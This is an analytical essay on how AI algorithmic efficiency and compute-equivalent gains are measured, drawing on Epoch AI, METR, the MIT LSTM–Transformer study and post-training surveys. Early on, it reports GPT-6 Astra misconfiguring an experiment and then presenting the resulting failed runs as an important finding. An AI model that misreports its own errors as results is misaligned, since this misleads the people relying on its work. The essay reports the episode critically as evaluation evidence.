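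In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the output by the standards that apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

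The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of any model.

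METR's November report found a similar divide. It says public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also added open-ended tasks, and models did poorly on some of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

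A gap of this kind makes an efficiency rate too high only if the gap is widening. If usefulness in real work always lagged behind test scores by the same factor, it would grow just as fast as the scores.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than extrapolated from June to October 2026, though this covers only a few months at one company. Critics objected that the ECI may be the wrong starting point and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would keep the internal horizon short however good the models became.

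Results from the Remote Labor Index suggest the opposite. The best agent automated 2.5% of its freelance projects when the index came out, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%. Some of that sixfold rise came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Still, human judges saw rapid progress on work that has no answer key. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though with very different time horizons.

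One reason to expect uneven progress is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's main tasks are of that kind, so the rates of 16- and 36-fold probably overstate how quickly developers can reproduce a model's usefulness in work that depends on judgment, though no one has measured by how much.

### How much to discount measured gains

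Two well-known forecasts adjusted for this problem. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" report estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, and Tom Davidson's work on takeoff speeds models how quickly AI might then advance. Epoch AI notes that Cotra lowered her estimate of efficiency progress partly because researchers measure progress on things they can easily test, and that Davidson makes a similar argument. Developers work hardest on what they measure, so the compute needed to reach a given test score should fall faster than the compute needed for everything else people want from a model.

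Ho guesses in the same post that a small discount is enough because models do generalise to some extent, but admits being unable to give its size more precisely. The close fit between the composite index and the time horizon is consistent with this guess, although both rely heavily on tests with clear answers.

Cotra's original forecast put the median date for such AI at around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander has since argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated efficiency progress. That suggests the overall estimate of efficiency progress was too low, but the deduction for narrow measurement could still have been right if the starting figure was wrong.

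### Last year's tasks or this year's

People give models different work as the models improve, so "as useful as last year's model" can mean equally good at what people asked for last year or at what they ask for now.

Suppose an old model succeeds at 90% of short requests and 20% of long projects, while a cheaper new one succeeds at 88% and 45%. If 95% of last year's work consisted of short requests, the old model would complete 86.5% of it and the new one 85.9%. If half of this year's work consists of long projects, the figures are 55% and 66.5%. Whether the new model has caught up therefore depends on which year's work is held fixed, just as measured inflation depends on whether economists use last year's shopping basket or this year's.

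This year's tasks will usually make progress look faster, because developers train new models for the work customers currently want. The result can be sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thought the improved tasks were worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". In the round-number calculation above, however, the shorter doubling time raises the yearly fall in compute from 37-fold to almost 120-fold.

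Evaluators who want to track the frontier have good reason to keep changing the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading because a top model is no longer worth paying for on many other tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

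The charting task was the one to keep for measuring catch-up. A halving time has to start from a level that some model has already reached, and no model has yet reached such a level on most of Epoch AI's other tasks. With the charting task still in place, someone could look each year for the model trained with the least compute that can make an acceptable chart.

Tadepalli's model of AI research separates efficiency, which is doing the same tasks better or more cheaply, from capability, which is becoming able to do new tasks. Within a task, the model treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so doing excellent work is equivalent to doing adequate work for less. Epoch AI's results show where this assumption fails. A chart that is too cluttered to publish is not a replacement for one that a designer could use, even at a tenth of the cost.

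## How high to set the level

After choosing what to hold fixed, a researcher still has to choose its level, such as a loss of 3.0 or 2.5, or a score of 60% or 85%. The same measure can give different halving times at different levels, even over the same years. On ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gave 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 5.4 months at 84%. Small samples and badly placed thresholds explain some of these differences. Others may be real, because some improvements, called scale-dependent, can save a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one.

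### Parallel curves and steeper curves

Take an old recipe and a new one, and subtract from each model's loss the part that no model can avoid. The rest usually falls as a power of the training compute, C:

old recipe: a/Cᵐ

new recipe: b/Cⁿ

The efficiency gain is the compute the old recipe would need to match a new model trained with C, divided by C. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain = (a/b)^(1/m) × C^(n/m − 1).

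If the exponents m and n are equal, the last factor is 1. The two curves are then parallel on a logarithmic plot, and the gain is the same at every level. If n is larger than m, the new curve is steeper and the gain grows with compute. Higher levels take more compute to reach, so the gain over the same years is larger and the halving time is shorter.

### The Transformer's gain over the LSTM

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the best direct evidence for steeper curves. Researchers at MIT compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They trained both designs at several sizes on the same web text and put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for each. They also built a "retro" Transformer without four improvements made since 2017.

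The retro and modern Transformers had nearly parallel curves, so those four improvements saved about the same share of compute at every size tested. Switching between two common optimizers also had little effect on the slope, but replacing the LSTM with a Transformer changed it. According to Epoch AI, the first version of the study found a 6.3-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶.

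Those two points allow a rough extrapolation. Compute rose 30-fold between them and the gain rose 4.1-fold, so the exponent on C is ln 4.1 / ln 30, or about 0.42. Increasing compute by another factor of 3.3 million, to 10²³ FLOP, would multiply the gain by about 520, to roughly 14,000.

The study extrapolated a 21,400-fold gain for 2025, when training compute on its trend line was near 10²³ FLOP. That total includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, an estimate the researchers took from other papers. Without it, the total is about 10,700-fold, reasonably close to the result from two points.

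If each of these gains had built up over six years, the halving times would be very different:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3× | 27 |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26× | 15 |
| 10²³ (extrapolated) | about 14,000× | 5 |

The study identifies one other scale-dependent change, the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule. It calculates this gain from published scaling laws instead of measuring it. The gain is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 7-fold at 10²³. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before they adopted Chinchilla's, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

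### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter the size of the small GPT-2 used in the speedrun. The runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. A claim about 10²³ FLOP is therefore about training runs that use at least 100,000 times as much compute as any in the study, and at least a million times as much as any of its LSTM runs.

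Even the 26-fold figure seems to depend on a fitted line. An LSTM would need 26 times 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 8 × 10¹⁷, to match the Transformer at that point, and none of the LSTMs was trained with that much compute.

Small errors in the slopes have a large effect on the estimated gain over such a distance. In the study's revised version, the exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the gain grows as C to the power 0.39. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072, the power would be 0.29, and extrapolating from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP would give a gain about four times smaller. An error of that size is quite possible, since the researchers found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

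At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers' estimate for 2023, the combined gain from all the changes fell by about half between the first version and the revised one, from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. The extrapolated gain from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer at 2017's compute fell from about 91-fold to 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated that gain at 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

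Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether designs differ in slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites Droppo and Elibol, who found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in modelling speech, and Hestness and colleagues, who saw little change in slope between designs. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, but the thousands-fold figure at the frontier is much less certain.

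### When scaling up an old idea looks like a new one

If an invention's efficiency gain grows with compute, developers can appear to make progress just by training larger models. The first version of the study gives an example in which developers stop improving the modern Transformer but keep raising its training compute at the historical rate. Its efficiency gain over the LSTM then grows by 63% a year, so someone using the LSTM as the baseline would conclude that the compute needed was halving every 17 months. Someone using an ordinary Transformer without mixture-of-experts as the baseline would find a constant twofold gain, and therefore no progress.

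A serious objection to the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found for perplexity is that it is partly an artefact of their method. Models grew quickly after 2017, and the larger ones gained more from the Transformer. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes the same percentage saving at every size, so it can attribute this extra gain to the passage of time. It would then count the growing benefit of one or two old inventions as a steady supply of new ones.

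The regression's data include small and large models from the same years, which reduces this error, but only slightly, because compute rose so closely with time.

The MIT researchers tested their explanation by adding up the gains they could identify. In the revised version, these gains total 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM contributes 352-fold and the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The trend from Ho and colleagues implies 22,000-fold, so a factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data or the many smaller inventions that the study left out could account for it. But the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, so coming near it only weakly supports the explanation.

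Ho accepts much of this criticism. In the Epoch AI post, Ho writes that almost all existing estimates were misleading, because much of the measured gain could come from scaling up a few innovations. As one reason, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that.

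But Ho doesn't think scale dependence is the whole explanation. The study's first version implies an efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year, well below Ho's best guess of 10. It did not test better training data or post-training, and both may matter a great deal. Ho also points out that models improved considerably over the year before the post without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than a steeper curve does.

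The argument is also weaker against catch-up rates taken directly from lists of models. No LSTM reached GPT-4's level, so a line through the models that did starts with a Transformer and leaves out the gain over the LSTM. Such lines also don't reliably get steeper at higher levels. In Ho and colleagues' direct comparisons, the compute needed halved slightly faster at GPT-2's loss than at the much lower loss of Gopher. Scher's thresholds on the composite index show no steady pattern either. There are too few models at each level to rule out scale dependence, but the fast catch-up rates of recent years need either a different explanation or a newer invention whose gain also grows with scale.

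### Newer improvements and caps on training runs

The gain from mixture-of-experts may grow with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumed a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ in size, but in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

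Reasoning training probably depends on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. No one has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute. Other improvements may help less as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, argues that filtering helps small training runs but that unfiltered data works best with enough compute.

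These differences matter for proposals to cap the size of training runs. One draft international agreement would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, partly because its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year.

Forethought argues that the threefold rate is too high for this purpose, because part of it came from larger training runs that a cap would forbid. Using the first version of the MIT study, it calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 when compute grows as it actually did, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so the slower rate would be a poor forecast for developers who already use one.

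A cap would therefore stay effective for longer if most future improvements only help large runs than if they mainly help small ones, as data filtering seems to. The comparison with LSTMs can't show which kind will be more common. Regulators would do better to track progress at levels that developers can reach with training runs below the cap.

### What running prices show at different levels

Training compute data are too sparse to compare many levels. The prices customers pay to run a model are easier to find, and they also fall at different rates depending on the level. These prices don't measure training cost, and they reflect model size, hardware and providers' profit margins as well as better methods.

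To measure how the price of running AI models changed, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that could match an earlier one on a benchmark, then fitted a line to the prices over time. It left out reasoning models because their long answers make the price per token misleading. Across six benchmarks, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The table includes the 9×, 40× and 900× rates, along with two rates calculated from the fitted prices. GPQA Diamond is a difficult subset of the GPQA science questions.

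| Model to match | Benchmark and score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in running price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU, 68% | 6 | March 2023 to October 2024 | 9× |
| GPT-4 | GPQA Diamond, 33% | 6 | March 2023 to December 2024 | 40× |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPQA Diamond, 50% | 6 | November 2023 to December 2024 | about 47× |
| GPT-4o | GPQA Diamond, 53% | 4 | May to December 2024 | 900× |
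| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA Diamond, 56% | 4 | June 2024 to February 2025 | about 250× |

Prices fell faster at higher levels overall, but the jump from 47-fold to 900-fold a year comes from raising the threshold by three points, which is about the standard error of a GPQA Diamond score. Both lines end with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that cost $0.12 per million tokens. The higher threshold excludes GPT-4 Turbo, so its line starts six months later, with GPT-4o at $7.50. The price then fell about 62-fold in seven months, and extending the fitted line to a full year gives the 900-fold rate.

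The measured rate depends on the period as well as the level. When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and rates generally rose even at levels that models had reached before then. No one can measure the price of a high level until a model reaches it, so price trends for high levels tend to cover later years. Some of the apparent effect of a higher level therefore arises because prices in general fell faster in those years.

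Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a more closely matched period, April 2024 to November 2025, and far more models. They also calculated the price of running the whole benchmark by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices from 93 models. The price of running the test fell 31-fold a year in the highest group of scores, halving every 2.4 months, but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest group, halving every 16 months.

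The overall rates were lower than Epoch AI's. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the price for a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to counting tokens, studying a later period and having almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

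Competition between companies explains part of the fall. For scores between 40% and 60%, the prices of closed models dropped suddenly while those of open-weight models did not, which suggests that companies cut their margins. Any provider can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay closer to the cost of computation. Using only open-weight models and allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods and data lowered the price about threefold a year. Prices for open-weight models also fell faster at higher scores, so margins alone don't explain why the level matters.

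We still can't assume this pattern holds for training, since a small model trained on more text can be cheaper to run without being cheaper to train. While the price of a fixed score fell, the price of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Someone who always wants the best model can therefore face rising costs even as every older level of performance gets cheaper.

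### Picking a level for the question

The best starting point is the budget of whoever the question is about. To learn what a university group or a small company will be able to train, an analyst should estimate how much compute it can afford and choose a level that current recipes reach with about that much. This level will usually be low, and if gains grow with scale, a rate measured at a higher one would exaggerate how quickly the group's options improve.

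Low levels can also mislead if the first model in the data scored far above them, as GPT-4 did for Scher's lowest thresholds. The level should be close to the first model's score and clearly above what a model can get by guessing.

Levels near the frontier are more relevant to a government that wants to know how soon others could train today's most dangerous models. But few models have reached those levels, and only recently. Epoch AI required at least four prices for each line, which allowed the 900-fold rate, based on seven months of data. Requiring at least a year of data as well would have excluded it. When the data cover less than a year, it is safer to report the measured fall and its dates than to convert it to a yearly rate.

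A middle level, one that many developers have reached over two or three years, gives the most stable estimate, but analysts can't assume that estimate holds at other levels. With enough models, an analyst should calculate the halving time at several levels and state the training compute at each. If the halving time shortens steadily as the level rises, and still does so when any one model is left out, scale dependence is a plausible cause. If it rises and falls from one level to the next, the differences probably come from the choice of models.

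## Expressing an improvement as equivalent training compute

A halving time combines the effects of everything that changed between two recipes. Researchers also want to know how much a single change contributed, such as a new optimizer or a better way of prompting. Test scores are a poor unit for this, because seven more points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Researchers therefore usually convert each improvement into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to reach the same performance without it.

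### From points to compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the CEG in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the second result.
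4. Divide C′ by C.

The models should be the right size for their compute, as under the Chinchilla rule. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain may only make up for poor training.

Suppose a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a new prompting method adds 7 points. Getting those 7 points from compute alone would take 10^(7/10), or about 5, times as much compute, so the method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is about 5. If the score rises by 20 points per tenfold increase instead, the CEG is 10^(7/20), or about 2.2. If it rises by only 2 points, the CEG is more than 3,000. A high CEG can therefore mean either that the improvement is very good or that extra compute hardly helps on that test.

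One of Davidson and colleagues' estimates works this way. OpenAI researchers trained a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems, on human judgments of every step instead of only the final answer. This raised the test score by about 8 points. Without step-by-step judgments, a model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller model, so the CEG was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

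### Gains from improving finished models

The verifier is a post-training enhancement, a technique that developers apply after a model's initial training. Davidson and colleagues surveyed it and other such techniques, using results from other researchers' papers. Most had a CEG above 5 and some were above 20, and applying them usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. But several made the model much more expensive to run.

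| Technique | Test | CEG | Extra training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | about 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | over 26 | none | 5 to 50× |
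| A verifier that picks from 100 solutions | GSM8K | over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| LATS, a program that has the model search for and test solutions | HumanEval (programming) | over 10 | none | 80× |
| Minerva, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | MATH | over 67 | 10% | unchanged |

The same technique can produce very different gains on different tests. Toolformer had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement in translation. Retrieval barely helped on two of the four text collections used to test it.

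InstructGPT's CEG varied the most between tasks. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 by fine-tuning it on human demonstrations of following instructions, then using reinforcement learning to train it to produce answers that people rated highly. These steps took about 0.3% as much compute as pre-training. Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG of over 3,900 on instruction following, as judged by human raters. On three tests of truthfulness and summarization it was over 130, because the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On many other language tests there was no gain.

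If the compute needed falls threefold a year, those three results for the same model would equal 7.5, 4.5 and zero years of progress. Davidson and colleagues call the highest figure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning optimized exactly what the raters were scoring. The improvement is real for someone who wants a model that follows instructions, but it is a poor measure of how much more the model knows or how well it reasons.

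### Lower bounds and model families

Many of the estimates are lower bounds because few papers test enough models to draw a scaling curve. Davidson and colleagues instead looked for a small model with the improvement that beat a larger model without it. Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and outscored GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much, so its CEG was over 20.

The size of such a bound depends on which models the original researchers tested. InstructGPT's bound of 130 is the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest models in the comparison, so it could not have been higher, however good the technique was. A technique with a bound of 20 may therefore be better than one with a bound of 100.

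Even a lower bound can be too high if the larger model was badly trained. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model how to reason step by step, improved the GSM8K score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling up to the 540-billion-parameter version did. This implies a CEG of about 9. But Google trained both models on the same 780 billion tokens, which was too few for the larger one. With more text, the larger model would have done better, and the prompting would have looked less valuable.

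Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a newer family of models that was probably better trained. The CEG was lower, at 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests, partly because most of these tests involved less mathematics. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the formula gave a meaningless value of 0.05, equivalent to a 95% reduction in training compute, even though the prompting raised the largest model's score by more than 10 points. This happened because the largest model did worse than a smaller one without the prompting, so extra compute appeared to lower the score.

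Published results may also exaggerate typical gains, because researchers can choose the tests on which their technique does best and are more likely to compare it with a much larger model when the comparison is favorable.

### Why separate gains cannot be multiplied

Two improvements with a CEG of 5 each would have a combined CEG of 25 only if the second saved the same share of compute in a model that already had the first. But improvements often correct the same mistakes. For Minerva, Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning had a CEG of 5 on GSM8K. Adding majority voting, where the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, raised the total only to 6. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, adding majority voting raised the total from 5 to 12.

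DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early programming model, shows the same problem in more detail. Its developers added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although the score fell slightly after three of the additions. Together, the six techniques improved the score about as much as a sixfold increase in compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues had too little data to measure how quickly returns diminish, but multiplying gains soon gives absurd results. Multiplying the six in the table would give a combined gain of almost 400 million-fold.

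The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT comes from multiplying two estimates. Fine-tuning improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in compute would have, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying is safer here than in most cases because OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to models that had already been fine-tuned. But no one could check the total directly, because no GPT-3 model was anywhere near 3,900 times larger than the smallest one.

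For the same reason, a list of individual gains does not give a yearly rate of progress in post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists only one yearly figure for post-training alone, an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic's safety policy, which does not explain the estimate.

The alternative is to measure improvements in combination. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by training small language models with and without several well-known changes. The changes that help at every scale had a combined compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of up to 3.5. The models had about 165 million parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

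### The gain from reasoning

Reasoning training came after Davidson and colleagues' survey. In 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated the value of reasoning training by comparing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on. They fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute to OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high setting had a CEG of about 9.

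Gains on two sets of competition mathematics problems were also around tenfold. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found gains of 1 to 100 times, again centred on about 10. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens, its gain on a mock AIME, an American mathematics contest, was four times its gain on GPQA Diamond.

Ho and Berg looked at every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection for which they had scores from matching pairs of models. Reasoning helped on most of them, but about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. For example, reasoning models did little better on GeoBench or on a test of creative writing.

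Ho and Berg could also roughly separate two causes, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. They attributed the gain that it showed over Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off to reasoning training, and the further gain from turning it on to longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold from each.

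The split is probably less clear-cut, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some of the gain attributed to training may therefore have come from longer answers. Extended thinking then raised the number of tokens another 10- to 20-fold. Someone who cannot afford those longer answers should expect a gain closer to 3 than to 10.

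The estimates may also be too low. Like the single line through all models on the composite index, the fitted curve includes the benefit of newer models' better methods in the effect of compute, so it understates the compute equivalent to o1's score. Leaked test questions could also have raised o1's score, which would make the estimates too high. A roughly tenfold gain on mathematics and science tests is a reasonable reading, but it should not be applied to writing or to locating photographs.

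### How developers measure gains in 2026

Developers use the same ratio to decide which changes to include in a new model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for its first open-weight model. It trained a series of baseline models of increasing size and fitted a curve to their loss,

L = aCᵇ + c,

where b is negative and c is the loss that the baseline would approach with unlimited compute. If a changed recipe reaches loss L with compute C, then

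gain = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b).

The second factor is the compute at which the baseline curve reaches L. Reflection AI calls the result "compute efficiency", but it is a CEG measured by loss.

The company treats differences of less than 5% as noise. On the flat curve that Kaplan and colleagues found, 5% more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.25%, so random variation between training runs can easily hide a small gain. A change also has to help across model sizes without making training unstable or harming results on other tests.

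Reflection AI periodically combines many changes and trains the next-larger model with them, rather than relying on multiplying their separate gains. If the result performs as predicted, it becomes the new baseline. This can reveal changes that interfere with each other. The company also limits the data in its small runs so that they repeat each source about as often as the full run will. Otherwise, a small run might use only fresh text, making a change look good that would do poorly once the data started repeating.

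Many individual gains are small. *LeRoPE* (2026) tests a method that lets a model learn how to encode token positions. At the largest size tested, 2.5 billion parameters, the standard method needed 3.4% more compute to match it. That is below Reflection AI's threshold, although noise differs between experiments. The improvement held in all three repeated runs at 217 million parameters, but the researchers trained their largest models only once.

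Small gains are also sensitive to how researchers fill in the curve between baseline models. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so a straight line between two points lies above the true curve, which makes the baseline look worse than it is and exaggerates the gain. *LeRoPE* reduces this error by interpolating against the logarithm of compute.

If both recipes have the same largest budget, the better one will usually end with a lower loss than any baseline run, which leaves no baseline runs to interpolate between. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), which compares optimizers, instead extends a line through the two nearest runs of Adam, the standard optimizer. That is fairly safe for a gain of a few percent, but the estimate of a large gain depends mostly on the extrapolation.

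An improvement's effect on loss can also shrink while its CEG stays constant. Two parallel scaling curves have a constant compute ratio, but *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the difference in loss between them falls towards zero. For example, suppose doubling the compute removes 10% of the loss above the unavoidable minimum. A design with a CEG of 2 lowers the loss by 0.1 when the baseline is 1.0 above the minimum, but by only 0.01 when the baseline is 0.1 above. Whether the smaller difference matters depends on how much it improves the model's abilities.

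### A compute multiplier for research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a similar ratio to measure how well AI models design experiments. A model proposes experiments on a machine-learning problem, and a separate coding agent runs them on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The compute multiplier is the chip time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

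The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But in the same experiments, their final scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The difference may arise because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a modest improvement in the experiments can save many hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn caution that the multiplier and its doubling time depend on the tasks, the compute budget, the coding agent and the skill of the experts. A direct comparison with the expert also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. They partly correct for this by comparing newer models with a strong earlier model and converting the result back to the human scale.

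### Effective compute

Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) over a reference recipe. It lets forecasters measure larger budgets and better methods on one scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

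An effective compute figure means little without its reference recipe and the test used to measure its CEG. For example, by the estimates above, o1 has about nine times GPT-4o's effective compute on GPQA Diamond but hardly any more on GeoBench.

The direction of the comparison also matters if an improvement's gain grows with scale. Suppose a new recipe has a gain of 10 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 25 in a run of 10²¹. The old recipe would need 25 times as much compute to match a 10²¹ FLOP run of the new one. But the new recipe needs 10²⁰ FLOP to match a 10²¹ FLOP run of the old one, which is only a 10-fold reduction. Effective compute is based on the first figure, and catch-up progress is based on the second. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore defines the CEG as a function of compute instead of a single number.

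Tadepalli uses "effective compute" in a different sense, to mean the amount of AI research that a fixed stock of chips can do, which depends on inference compute. Tadepalli also objects to models that measure all research labour in one unit, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A training-compute scale has a similar problem when forecasters treat a narrow gain as equivalent to the broader improvement that more pre-training usually brings.

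### Equivalents beyond any possible training run

For MATH, Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute. From this line, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1,700 for Minerva's fine-tuning and 1.2 million for fine-tuning with majority voting. Even the smallest PaLM took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, and 1.2 million times that is about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is several hundred times less than 4.5 × 10²⁸.

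Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high and suspect that the line does not fit the true curve. The direct comparison is more useful because it shows that an 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat a PaLM with 67 times as many parameters. Both chips and text are obstacles to training the imagined equivalent. Ho and Berg point out that there is not enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, and that filling the gap with synthetic data would probably change the scaling curve.

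Some improvements have no equivalent in training compute. In Reflection AI's formula, the baseline would never reach a loss at or below c, however much compute it used. METR (2026) makes the same point about the spending needed to reach a fixed score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score. An agent that browses the web, stores memories and runs code can do things that no language model can do without those tools. Davidson and colleagues left such cases out and suggested comparing agents with other agents instead.

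### Distillation and borrowed compute

Distillation can produce a very high CEG because the calculation normally leaves out the compute used to train the larger teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT language model with about 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI describes this as a 30- to 40-fold reduction in compute for roughly the same capability. A proper CEG would instead compare DistilBERT with an ordinary model that reaches the same 97%, which could need much less compute than BERT did.

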